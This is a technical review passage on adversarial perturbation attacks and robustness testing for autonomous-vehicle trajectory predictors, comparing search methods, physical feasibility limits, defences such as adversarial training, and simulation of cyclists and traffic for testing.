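Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, described the search that later studies refine or criticise. They imagine someone driving a car near an automated vehicle along a path that a program has worked out in advance. The program shifts each position in the car's recorded history $H$ a little. It looks for the set of shifts $\Delta$ that minimises

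$$L(\Delta) = -\frac{1}{L_P}\sum_{k=1}^{L_P} f\big(P_k(H+\Delta),\,F_k\big).$$

Here $P_k$ is the predictor's output at the $k$-th moment, $F_k$ is the recorded future, $f$ is a measure of error, and $L_P$ is the number of successive predictions that the search tries to spoil. The minus sign makes the largest error the smallest value of $L$. For $f$, the researchers used ADE, FDE and the average shift of the prediction to the left, right, front or rear:

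$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat p_t - p_t)\cdot r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is a vector of length one in the chosen direction. A search for a leftward shift can make a car that drives straight on look as if it were about to change lanes.

Without limits, the search would put the car somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues allow each position to move by at most 1 m, because a 1.7 m wide car driving in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can shift that far and still stay in the lane. They also calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration over all the test data, and require every value on the altered trajectory to lie within $\mu \pm 3\sigma$. If a set of shifts breaks any limit, the program multiplies all the shifts by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit.

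They used two kinds of search. Projected gradient descent needs access to the inside of the predictor. In each round, the program calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of each coordinate on $L$, takes a small step against it, and then returns to the permitted set $C$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Pi_C\big(\Delta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\Delta)\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_C$ usually picks the nearest permitted point. This study uses the shrinking factor instead. The search ran for up to 100 rounds.

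Suppose a very simple predictor takes a car's last two positions, half a second apart, and assumes the car keeps the same velocity for the next three seconds. If the search moves the last position sideways by $\delta_0$ and the one before it by $\delta_1$, the predicted end point moves sideways by $\delta_0 + 6(\delta_0-\delta_1) = 7\delta_0 - 6\delta_1$. Each search step therefore pushes the two positions in opposite directions. With a limit of 0.2 m on each shift, the search ends at $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and $\delta_1 = -0.2$, and the end point has moved by 2.6 m, more than half a lane. Real predictors are more complicated, although one of the three that Zhang and colleagues tested relies mainly on the last two positions.

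Particle swarm search needs only the predictor's output, so a tester can use it on a product whose supplier keeps the network secret. It maintains a group of candidate shifts $\Delta_i$, each with a velocity $v_i$, and updates them by

$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + c_1 r_1 (b_i - \Delta_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - \Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i + v_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is the best set of shifts that candidate $i$ has found so far, $g$ is the best set that any candidate has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues used ten candidates for up to 100 rounds, or about 1,000 runs of the predictor per case, with $w = 1$, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 0.3$. The two searches did about equally well. The researchers attribute this to the small number of coordinates and the tight limits, which leave little to search.

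### Errors of 150%, and what they depend on

The researchers tested three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++) on 100 random cases from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes contain city traffic, and NGSIM contains motorway traffic. The search raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62.2% of the attacks, the prediction shifted by more than 1.85 m (half a lane) on average. This count appears to include forward and backward shifts, for which half a lane is not an obvious threshold. The effect varied widely. The ADE of GRIP++ rose from 1.97 m to 7.14 m on Apolloscape, but only from 7.29 m to 9.24 m on NGSIM, where its error was already high.

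Small changes to a trajectory substantially increased prediction error. On Apolloscape, the search raised ADE by 239% when it could move positions by up to 1 m, and by 86% when the limit was 0.2 m. When one altered trajectory had to worsen every prediction over three seconds, ADE rose by only 142%, and the share of shifts larger than half a lane fell from 53.6% to 22%. This harder test is more relevant because an automated vehicle makes new predictions several times a second, and an error in only one of them may disappear before the vehicle reacts.

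About 90% of the trajectories that the researchers optimised against one predictor also increased the error of a different predictor, though usually by less. Those aimed at FQA produced only 16.5% as much error on Trajectron++, which uses more features of the trajectory. Where predictors share weaknesses, a tester could search one open model for failures and apply the results to several closed ones.

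The trajectories were flawed, however, because their acceleration changed far more often than in normal driving. A simple threshold on the variance of acceleration detected 88% of them, but it also flagged 27% of normal trajectories. The search had revealed that these predictors handle jitter badly. That is useful, but jitter is only one kind of unusual movement, and a cyclist who turns left in a smooth arc does not produce it.

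### Moving the controls instead of the positions

Cao, Xiao and colleagues argue that limits taken from the data are too loose. In nuScenes, the largest acceleration exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The recorded positions are half a second apart, which is too far for a reliable estimate of acceleration or curvature (one divided by the turning radius). AdvDO therefore fits a denser path through the recorded positions and then alters the controls, acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$, rather than the positions. A vehicle model calculates where the car ends up. In the form used by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), each time step first updates the speed $v$ and the heading $\theta$ from the controls and then moves the car's position $p$ along the new heading:

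$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t, \qquad p' = p + v'\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta',\ \sin\theta').$$

A prime marks the value one step later, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. As long as the controls are moderate, a car could drive the path. AdvDO also penalises collisions with other road users and large departures from the recorded path.

Cao and colleagues compared the searches on 150 scenes from nuScenes. AgentFormer, a predictor with access to a map, had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.83 m on the unaltered scenes. Zhang's search raised it to 2.34 m, but 10% of the altered trajectories broke the limit on curvature. With limits from real vehicles, the same search raised the error only to 1.88 m, while AdvDO raised it to 3.39 m without breaking the limits. The pattern was similar for Trajectron++, whose error was 1.88 m without an attack, 1.93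 m under the corrected search and 3.20 m under AdvDO. The 150% increase in the original study is therefore a poor estimate of what a real car could do to a predictor, although a search that stays within physical limits can still raise the error by 70% to 85%.

A variant of AdvDO gives reason to doubt even those figures. When the researchers kept the car's current position, speed and heading as recorded and altered only its earlier history, AgentFormer's error was 2.23 m. About three quarters of the extra error in the full attack therefore depended on changing the car's current state. A prediction should change when that state does, so comparing it with the recorded future is no longer a fair test.

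### When the recorded future no longer follows

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues illustrate this objection with a car that is about to turn left. The search alters the car's history so that it arrives too fast or too far over to make the turn, and the predictor outputs a path straight on. This scores as a large error against the recorded turn, but the prediction is right because the altered car would have to go straight on. In such cases, comparing the recorded future with predictions from an altered past is not a useful test of the predictor.

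Their remedy is to alter the future as well. The program changes the controls over the whole trajectory, past and future, so that the car drives from its altered present into an altered future that has to stay close to the recorded one. Each acceleration may differ from the recorded value by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The resulting curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, a turning radius of 5 m. The search also adds the term

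$$-\ln(d_{\max} - d)$$

for every position, where $d$ is its distance from the recording and $d_{\max}$ is 0.9 m, the space on each side of a 1.7 m car in a 3.5 m lane. The term grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9 m, so the search never crosses it. For the future, $d$ is the distance to the nearest point of the recorded path. The car may run slightly early or late, but it still has to make the turn.

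The researchers tested this on 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. Trajectron++ predicted the next 1.2 seconds from 1.2 seconds of history. The table shows the averages with each search set to maximise ADE. The last column is the increase in ADE divided by the largest shift in the history.

| What the search altered | ADE | Average acceleration | Largest shift in the history | Extra error per metre of shift |
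|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | none | none |
| Past positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m | 5.1 m |
| Past positions, Zhang's limits | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m | 4.1 m |
| Past controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m | 1.1 m |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m | 0.9 m |

The two searches that moved positions produced trajectories with an average acceleration of about five times gravity and turning radii of less than 5 cm. No car can do either, so the large errors on these trajectories are weak evidence of how Trajectron++ would behave in traffic. Altering the controls instead reduced the error to 1.030 m, and limiting the future motion as well reduced it to 0.250 m.

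The last column suggests why. Under both searches that altered the controls, the prediction moved about 1 m for every metre the car moved, roughly as expected if the predictor simply started from the shifted car. The limit on the future reduced the error mainly because it kept the past close to the recording. Over a horizon of 1.2 seconds, these figures show little sign of a special weakness in Trajectron++. They may even overstate the error slightly, because the researchers measured it against the recorded future, not the altered one.

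The same experiments also show that a search can miss the worst case. When the program was set to maximise FDE instead, with the same limits on past and future, it found trajectories with an ADE of 0.581 m. That is more than twice the ADE found by the search set to maximise ADE, so that search must have stopped well short of the maximum. A failure that a search finds is real if the trajectory is feasible and the comparison is fair, but a low error after a search does not rule out larger ones.

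Schumann and colleagues also proposed a search with a different aim, which is to find a car that will hit the automated vehicle while the predictions stay close to those for the original, harmless trajectory. With altered controls, 72% of the cases ended in a collision course that the predictions did not show, and ADE stayed at an ordinary 0.12 m. This is dangerous for a vehicle that brakes only when it predicts a collision. But the histories differed from the originals by at most 7 cm on average, so no predictor could reliably have told the dangerous cars from the harmless ones. The result therefore shows more about how little warning a history can give than about a fault in Trajectron++.

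### Why the limits on acceleration failed

Zhang's search was supposed to keep accelerations within bounds, but the average was 49 m/s². Schumann and colleagues believe the main cause is that the search limits only the total acceleration, not its difference from the recorded value. The limit on the total comes from the dataset, and theirs contained several simulated collisions. Even a few collisions can raise the limit so far that it is useless. A car that goes from 10 m/s to a standstill in one step of 0.1 seconds has a recorded deceleration of 100 m/s². If one value in 100 is like that and the rest have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the standard deviation of the whole set is about 10 m/s² and the search may use accelerations of up to about 30 m/s².

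The sampling rate is another likely cause. The zigzag from the simple predictor above moves a car 0.2 m to one side at one step and 0.2 m to the other side at the next. With positions half a second apart, as in two of Zhang's three datasets, this takes an acceleration of about 2.4 m/s². With steps of 0.1 seconds, as in the simulator data, it takes 60 m/s². A position limit of 1 m or 0.9 m therefore permits much more violent movement at higher sampling rates unless acceleration is also tightly limited. No separate experiment has tested either explanation. A tester could check the first by removing the collisions from the data and the second by repeating the search at several sampling rates.

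### Changing the road or the surroundings

Bahari and colleagues (2022) left the recorded movement alone and altered the road layout, looking for road shapes on which predictors send a vehicle off the road. Scoring predictions this way avoids the mismatch between past and future, since a path that leaves the road is wrong whatever the driver would have done next. However, it misses other kinds of failure, such as a predicted path that stays on the road but passes a cyclist on the wrong side.

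*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who interfere with the map that a predictor reads. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, 2025) describes an attack that places objects near a vehicle so that the automated vehicle mismeasures that vehicle's movement. Both attacks are security threats, but they are less useful for finding out how a predictor handles a person who moves unusually, because no one in these attacks does so.

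### Newer predictors and newer attacks

The error is modest on the simulator data, but not for every dataset and predictor. In *STEP* (2025), Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues applied the attack that limits the future trajectory to data from German roundabouts, using predictors trained on the same data. They allowed shifts of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m and measured minADE over six predictions.

| Predictor | Unaltered | Attack aimed at ADAPT, 0.25 m | Attack aimed at Wayformer, 0.25 m | Attack aimed at Wayformer, 1 m |
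|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 1.66 m | 1.83 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.21 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 12.60 m | 12.64 m | 12.66 m |

The researchers conclude that most of these predictors are very sensitive to small changes, and that an attacker would not need access to the predictor in the vehicle. ADAPT was the exception, as even the strongest attack on it raised its error only to 2.32 m.

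The errors in the other three rows are almost too regular. If the search had found real weak points, four times as much room should have produced larger errors, and an attack on Wayformer should have raised Wayformer's errors more than an attack on ADAPT did. Neither happened. A simpler explanation is that the errors come from the processing. The same vehicle model smooths every altered trajectory, and these predictors may fail on the smoothed data whatever the search does. Passing the unaltered trajectories through the vehicle model and scoring the predictors again would show whether the processing causes the errors. A tester who uses a VAE needs the same control.

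Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, found a similar jump for Trajectron++. On the roundabouts, its ADE rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m with shifts of at most 0.25 m, and to 6.335 m with shifts of up to 1 m. ADAPT's rose only from 0.537 m to 0.655 m with the smaller shifts. On the simulator's left turns, the error of Trajectron++ grew gradually, from 0.473 m to 0.663 m, 0.844 m and 2.057 m with limits of 0.25 m, 0.5 m and 1 m. This gradual growth looks like the result of a search, while the jump on the roundabouts may have the same cause as those in *STEP*.

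Their study was mainly about a defence that adds random noise to 20 copies of the history, runs the predictor on each and averages the results, so that no precise pattern of shifts has much effect. With noise on the controls during both training and use, the 4.989 m error on the roundabouts fell to 0.487 m. The error on ordinary trajectories rose to 0.376 m, about three times its previous value, though it barely changed in other combinations of model and data.

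In the journal version of the simulator study (2026), Schumann and colleagues extended the attack to two predictors and several datasets, and again found significant increases in error and collisions.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the search easier to run because it requires only a yes or no on whether the predictor's error exceeds a threshold. The search starts from a random change to the recording, large enough to push the error over the threshold. It then alternates between sideways steps, which keep the distance from the recording about the same, and steps back towards the recording, and keeps only those that leave the error above the threshold. After at most 1,000 steps, it has found a small change that pushes the error just over the threshold.

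On nuScenes and Apolloscape, Li and colleagues raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 with reported changes of 0.12 to 0.45 m. The factors depend largely on the thresholds. On nuScenes, the threshold was 7.5 m, and the two predictors without a map ended just above it, at 8.15 m and 8.27 m. The size of the change is more informative, because a developer can use it to see how close an ordinary trajectory lies to a large error. But the search does not limit acceleration. It relies on closeness to the recording to keep the movement plausible, which was not enough in the simulator study. Li and colleagues also score predictions against the recorded future, so the mismatch remains.

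### Training on adversarial trajectories

Developers can use the search to improve a predictor as well as to test it. In adversarial training, every update of the network has two parts. The program first looks for the shifts within a limit $\varepsilon$ that cause the largest error, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\phi(X+\delta,\,Y).$$

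Here $X$ is the history, $Y$ the recorded future and $\delta$ the shifts. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, found that this works badly for predictors that draw random codes. The randomness blurs the gradients that guide the search, and the constantly changing shifts make training unstable. They replaced the random code with its most likely value during the search, also trained on unaltered trajectories, and added trajectories from a vehicle model.

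Modified adversarial training cut AgentFormer's ADE under attacks of up to 0.5 m by 46%, from 5.09 m to 2.73 m, and raised its error on ordinary data by only 3%, from 1.86 m to 1.91 m. This looks like a good trade-off. Under attacks of up to 1 m, the ADE fell from 8.57 m to 2.86 m. Plain adversarial training did worse both under the 0.5 m attack (3.81 m) and on ordinary data (2.52 m).

However, the attack limited only positions, not acceleration, so the predictor may have become robust mainly to movements that no car can make. In the AdvDO study, a predictor trained on Zhang's less realistic trajectories was much less robust to attacks than one trained on AdvDO's.

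Adversarial training can also make the network slower to predict real turns, and the average error would not show this. The cyclist who turns left in the first worked example is only 0.39 m to the left of the straight path after half a second. That is within the 0.5 m limit, so adversarial training can produce nearly the same history by shifting a rider who goes straight on, and it pairs that history with the recorded straight future. The more firmly the network learns to ignore such a drift, the later it will predict a real turn. Anyone who uses adversarial training should therefore separately measure the error on the first second of real turns, before and after that training.

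### Searching for a cyclist's unusual ride

Zhang, Cao, Schumann, Li and their colleagues all describe attacks by motor vehicles. Adapting the software to cyclists would be fairly easy, since *STEP* already accepts bicycle trajectories. Setting the limits would be harder, because the 0.9 m in the simulator study comes from the width of a lane and a car, and a cyclist has no such lane. A slow rider can also turn with a radius of less than 5 m, while a fast one can't brake and lean as freely as the car model allows.

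Limits made for cars would also exclude the most important movement, the cyclist's left turn in the worked example. A cyclist riding straight has a curvature of zero, so limiting the change in curvature to 0.05 per metre permits no turn tighter than a radius of 20 m. The left turn has a radius of 8 m, and after one second the rider is already 1.5 m to the side of the straight path. A search that stays close to a straight ride will never find that turn. Staying close keeps the recorded future valid, but it limits the search to small variations on movements already in the recordings.

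Wider limits create the opposite problem. If the search can choose the future freely and scores the prediction against it, the easiest way to produce a huge error is to have a cyclist ride straight until the last observed moment and then swerve hard. Even the best possible predictor fails on that ride, because nothing in the history indicates the swerve. Whether such an error should count against a predictor is a separate question. The simulator cars that collided after an almost unaltered history are a milder example of the same problem. To find failures between these extremes, the tester has to know which movements a rider might plausibly make after a given history, and a recording of a single ride can't provide that.

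## The case for simulating the road user

A tester can run a simulated cyclist from the same history a thousand times and count how often it goes straight on, turns or swerves, whereas a recording shows only one outcome. These proportions let the tester distinguish a predictor that missed something likely from one that missed something very rare. Sampling in latent space doesn't give these proportions, and neither does a search against one predictor, because it selects rides for which the prediction fails.

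In a simulation, an unusual movement has a cause that the tester can vary. If a rider swerves because they noticed an opening car door late, the tester can change the reaction time, the speed or the width of the gap and see when the prediction starts to go wrong. The simulated rider can also respond to the ego vehicle, which a closed-loop test requires. These benefits depend on how good the model of the person is. Researchers base that model on the physics of riding, hand-written rules or recorded traffic. Some put a real person in the simulator instead.

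### A rider who has to stay upright

To turn left, a cyclist has to lean left, and to start leaning left the rider briefly steers right, so that the wheels move out from under the body. The rider then steers left to catch the fall and holds the lean through the bend. This first movement in the wrong direction is called countersteering, and most traffic simulations leave it out. Konrad, Happee and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Control Behavior of the Balancing Rider for Cycling Safety*, point out that popular traffic simulators such as SUMO and VISSIM use the same behavioural models for cyclists and drivers, with different settings. Many research models treat the cyclist as a point on a flat surface. In the version that the researchers used for comparison, the point's heading $\psi$ moves towards the wanted heading $\hat\psi$ according to

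$$\dot\psi = k_\psi(\hat\psi - \psi).$$

With $k_\psi = 2$ per second and a desired heading change of 20 degrees, the point immediately starts turning at 40 degrees per second. After half a second it has about 7 degrees left to turn, and it never goes past the desired heading.

The researchers' own model, the Balancing Rider, also tracks the lean angle $\varphi$, the steering angle $\delta$ and the rates at which both change. A standard set of equations, the Carvallo–Whipple model, treats the bicycle and rider as rigid bodies and calculates how these quantities develop. The simulated rider can influence them only by turning the handlebar with a torque

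$$T = k_1\varphi + k_2\delta + k_3\dot\varphi + k_4\dot\delta + k_5(\psi-\hat\psi).$$

The five gains $k_1$ to $k_5$, which can be positive or negative, describe a riding style. One set of gains produces a quick, sharp correction, while another produces a wide bend that overshoots the desired heading and swings back.

To find realistic gains, the researchers had ten cyclists ride towards five lights at the end of a 25 m track on a converted car park in Delft. Only one light was on at a time, and a different one came on about every 3 seconds in some runs and every 1.5 seconds in others. The cyclists rode at about 8, 11 or 14 km/h on a bicycle that measured its lean and steering. On average, a rider's heading began to change 0.69 seconds after the first steering movement, during which a cyclist at 11 km/h covers about 2 m. A predictor that receives only a box around the bicycle and rider would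 get almost no sign of the turn in that time. Some riders had settled on the new heading well before the next light came on, while others were still cornering.

The researchers then calculated the gains that best reproduced each of 218 changes of direction. The Balancing Rider's sideways position was off by 2.5 cm on average, compared with 12.5 cm for the flat point. In one slow turn with a large overshoot, the flat point ended about 1 m from the real rider. They also fitted a probability distribution to the riding styles, drew 1,000 simulated riders from it for each held-back turn, and compared them with the real rider. The closest simulated ride had a median ADE of less than 2 cm, against 6 cm for the flat point. Taking the best of 1,000 is a lenient test, but the flat point also failed a stricter one, because its 1,000 paths were so alike that the real turns had almost no probability under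 that model.

Konrad and colleagues simulated cyclists riding round an obstacle and calculated the time to collision, which is the time the cyclist would take to hit the obstacle at the current heading and speed. The median of each ride's lowest value was 2.6 seconds for the Balancing Rider and about 0.4 seconds longer for the flat point. Analysts often count anything below 1.5 seconds as a conflict, so a flat model could misclassify some conflicts as safe encounters.

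Very few of the simulated rides were extreme, such as the one in 1,000 that hit the obstacle. Testers would most want these rides, but the researchers say they can't tell whether such extremes are realistic or a side effect of extending the distribution beyond the data. Ten cyclists with an average age of 29, riding at constant speed, are too few to settle that. The cyclist in the first worked example rides at 18 km/h, which is faster than the speeds in the experiment. The researchers also note that tight turns need a more complicated version of the equations.

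The model also takes the desired heading as an input. It explains the path of a cyclist who has decided to turn left, including the wobble afterwards, but not why or how often cyclists decide to turn left without signalling.

### Writing the behaviour by hand

A programmer can script a road user's decisions. *CARLA2Real* (2024), an extension of the open-source driving simulator CARLA, lets a tester write a configuration file that makes another car drive through a red light, or a pedestrian step into the road, when the ego vehicle comes within a set distance. *Study on the Impacts of Hazardous Behaviors on Autonomous Vehicle Collision Rates* (2023) sets bad driving by fixed percentages. Its normal cars drive at up to 30 km/h, a speeding car at up to 45 km/h and an obstructive one at up to 15 km/h. Neither example involves a cyclist, but a cyclist who ignores a red light needs only a starting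 point, a speed and a trigger. If the cyclist sets off when the ego vehicle is 25 m from the crossing point and travelling at 30 km/h, the vehicle would reach it in 3 seconds at that speed.

The tester knows exactly which rule the scripted cyclist broke and can repeat the scene after every change to the predictor. But the behaviour has an artificial cause. The scripted cyclist rides through a red light because a car is 25 m away, whereas a real one does so because the road looks clear. If the script has no random element, every run also has the same future.

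Random elements are easy to add to a simulation. In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), Indaheng, Kim and colleagues used Scenic, a programming language in which the tester describes a scene with ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values, so each run produces a new version. The researchers wrote 25 Scenic programs, partly from American statistics on the events that precede crashes, and ran five of them in CARLA against the predictor LaneGCN. When oncoming cars drove straight on or changed lane once, minFDE was between 0.15 m and 0.39 m and the miss rate was 2% to 3%. When oncoming cars turned left across the junction, minFDE rose to 0.74 m in one scenario and 1.1 m in the other, with miss rates of 31% and 49%.

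This shows a developer where to look, and it is consistent with the difficulty predictors have with left turns on recorded data. The percentages are not estimates of how often LaneGCN would fail on the road, because the software that chose the versions learned from earlier runs and favoured those that produced errors, and the turning cars followed a path that a programmer had written. A different script for the same left turn could have produced quite different numbers.

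Berlincioni, Becattini and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories*, took the movements from recordings and left only the scene to the program. They cut recorded car trajectories into steps of a tenth of a second and described each step by its length and its change of direction. They then grouped similar steps into clusters and counted how often a step from one cluster followed a step from another. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that cluster $j$ followed cluster $i$, the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

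$$P(j\mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

Drawing one step after another from these probabilities, a process called a Markov chain, produces a new trajectory. If each step depends only on the one before it, the trajectory is erratic, so the researchers made each step depend on the previous two. With 100 clusters, this increases the number of states from 100 to 10,000, and many of them have few examples to count.

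Their program generates the paths first, then draws the roads by painting a strip about 6 m wide along each path. To give a single 2-second history several correct 4-second futures, it picks points on the future part of a path, starts new paths from them and draws roads around those as well. Berlincioni and colleagues used this to train a predictor, with good results. For testing, drawing the road around the path is a problem because nobody ever leaves the road on purpose. The data can't include a cyclist who cuts across the pavement to avoid a red light, for example. The chain also has no other road users, so nothing ever makes anyone swerve.

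The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that simple rules reproduce traffic as a whole fairly well but miss much of the variation between individuals. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to produce unusual individuals.

### Traffic models that learn from recordings

A learned traffic model copies this variation from recordings of many people and lets the simulated road users respond to each other. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, *UniMotion*, which works much like a language model, on Waymo's dataset. They cut the recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouped them into a vocabulary of 2,048 typical movements. A neural network uses the map and everyone's movements so far to calculate how likely each road user is to make each movement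 next. The simulator draws a movement for each road user from these probabilities, moves everyone forward by half a second, and runs the network again. Sixteen rounds make 8 seconds of traffic, and a second run from the same start gives different traffic.

Training such a network to copy the next recorded movement leaves a weakness. In a simulation the network has to continue from its own earlier choices, and small deviations can take it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Song and colleagues therefore trained it further on its own simulations. A simulated run earned a reward of

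$$R = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\Big) + \mathbf{1}\{\text{no collision}\},$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of the recorded motion at time $t$ according to the simulated runs, and the last term is 1 if the road user hit nothing and 0 otherwise. The second term makes the traffic more realistic on average, since real road users seldom collide. It also trains the network to avoid some of the events that a safety tester is looking for.

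The first term comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the main public comparison of such models. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, and requires simulated road users to respond to whatever the automated vehicle does. *UniMM* (2025) explains that each entrant simulates 8 seconds of traffic 32 times from one second of history. The evaluator then uses the 32 runs to calculate how probable the recorded traffic was on nine measures. Four concern speed, turning and their rates of change, three concern collisions and distances to others, and two concern the edge of the road. A weighted average of the nine gives a score between 0 and 1.

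A simplified version with one yes-or-no measure shows how this affects rare behaviour. Suppose a cyclist turns left in one of 100 recorded scenes and rides on in the other 99. One simulator never produces a left turn, and the other produces one in 1% of its runs, matching the recordings. The score in each scene is the probability the simulator assigned to what happened.

| Simulator | Score when the cyclist rides on | Score when the cyclist turns | Average over 100 scenes |
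|---|---|---|---|
| Never turns | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.990 |
| Turns in 1% of runs | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 |

The simulator without left turns gets the better score. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would reverse the order, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The real score has nine measures and finer categories, but it also averages over scenes after taking the exponential, so it probably creates the same incentive. The 32 runs are also too few to check rare behaviour. Even a perfect simulator would leave out something that a road user does 1% of the time from all 32 runs in 72% of cases.

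In the 2025 results that Song and colleagues list, *UniMotion* scored highest at 0.785, just ahead of two competitors at 0.785 and 0.783. Its component scores ranged from 0.92 for staying on the road to 0.49 for speed and turning. The low figure is hard to interpret because people ride and drive differently in the same situation, so no simulator could reach 1 on speed and turning. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 in the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A simulator whose cyclists follow car-like rules can evidently earn much of the score from ordinary traffic alone.

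A high score does not guarantee sensible road users either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a network trained on 52 days of human driving with networks trained mainly by self-play, which means driving among simulated traffic. The network trained on human driving scored highest, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play network, but it collided more often and completed fewer journeys. Whether that makes it a worse stand-in for people depends on whether its extra collisions are the kind that people have, which the score doesn't measure.

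### Steering the simulation towards crashes

Even a perfect simulation of ordinary traffic would waste most of a tester's time, because near-misses are rare. Several generators therefore take a recorded scene and replace one car's movement with a more dangerous one. Two of them, CAT and SEAL, use a trained predictor to generate possible futures for the car, then pick one that brings it close to the ego vehicle or forces a harsh reaction. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *RCG* that the results were too aggressive to be realistic. In one scene from SEAL, the other car drives across the lane towards the edge of the road, and the ego vehicle hits it in the side.

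To address this, the researchers used real crashes to learn what dangerous behaviour looks like. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and removed those with poor images, too little lead-up or an unavoidable collision. That left 144 crashes, from which image-recognition software extracted 385 approximate trajectories. The researchers labelled by hand who had caused the danger and whether each person's action had made it better or worse. They then trained a network to turn a road user's behaviour into a short code, so that unsafe behaviours had similar codes. They did most of the training on Waymo's recordings, which were labelled automatically, and refined the network with the crash data.

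To build a test scene, the predictor DenseTNT proposes 32 possible trajectories for the other car. The program keeps the six that pass closest to the path the ego vehicle took in earlier runs, then chooses the one whose code is most similar to those of known unsafe behaviour. The new scenes contained more near-misses and glancing blows and fewer side-on crashes. Their accelerations were closer to real ones than SEAL's were (a distance of 0.117 instead of 0.160), but their turning was no closer. The ego vehicles coped with 39% of the new scenes and 33% of SEAL's, which fits the aim of making the scenes less extreme.

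Stoler and colleagues used the scenes mainly to train vehicles. Averaged over seven kinds of test, the share of journeys completed successfully rose from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL and from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT. The gains are small, and results varied a good deal across the four training runs behind each figure, but the success rate did not fall in any of the fourteen comparisons.

The labels on the crash videos may be more useful to a tester than the generator. The researchers marked 117 actions as unsafe, and 83 of them consisted of doing nothing. In one video, a car brakes to soften the collision while a cyclist carries on without reacting. A predictor that assumes constant velocity would forecast the cyclist's path accurately, but a learned predictor trained on thousands of people giving way might not. Much of the dangerous behaviour in these videos is therefore ordinary movement that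 was dangerous only because somebody else was in the way, so neither a generator of odd paths nor a rider model without other traffic would find it.

The real crashes also have less influence than the name suggests. They shape the measure of similarity, but DenseTNT generates every candidate movement, and the unsafe behaviours used for comparison come from Waymo's recordings. A movement that DenseTNT never generates can't appear in a scene, however many crashes contain it.

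### What the simulator and the predictor both miss

The same limit applies to any traffic model trained on the predictor's own data. Suppose 3% of cyclists turn left at a certain kind of junction, but only 1% do in the recordings, perhaps because the recording cars drove mostly outside rush hour. The simulator and the predictor both learn 1%. In a test, the predictor's probabilities match the simulated traffic almost exactly, although both are wrong by a factor of three.

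*UniMotion* illustrates the problem clearly because a single network learns simulation, prediction and planning from the same recordings. Song and colleagues report that it has trouble predicting complex movements, especially sudden turns, and planning sudden U-turns, though they give examples rather than rates. Its simulated traffic probably also contains too few sudden turns, but there is no direct evidence of this. The simulator faults they describe are different, such as a collision in a crowded car park and cars that don't move at a green light.

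A simulator with the same blind spots as the predictor can still show whether the predictor handles rare movements in its training data badly. A predictor usually gives six futures, while a simulator can draw from all the movements it has learned, including those to which it assigns a low probability. If both have learned that 1% of cyclists turn left, the simulator will produce a left turn about once in 100 runs, and the tester can check whether the predictor's six futures include it. The simulator can't reveal how the predictor handles movements missing from both models' training data.

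A tester can measure the gap with recordings that neither model has seen. In the Berlin data that Oczko, Başaran and Dressler collected, 58 of 680 cyclists (8.5%) turned left. The tester could run the simulator 100 times from each of those 680 approaches and count the left turns to see whether they occur at a similar rate. The test takes little effort once someone has converted the smartphone recordings to the simulator's format.

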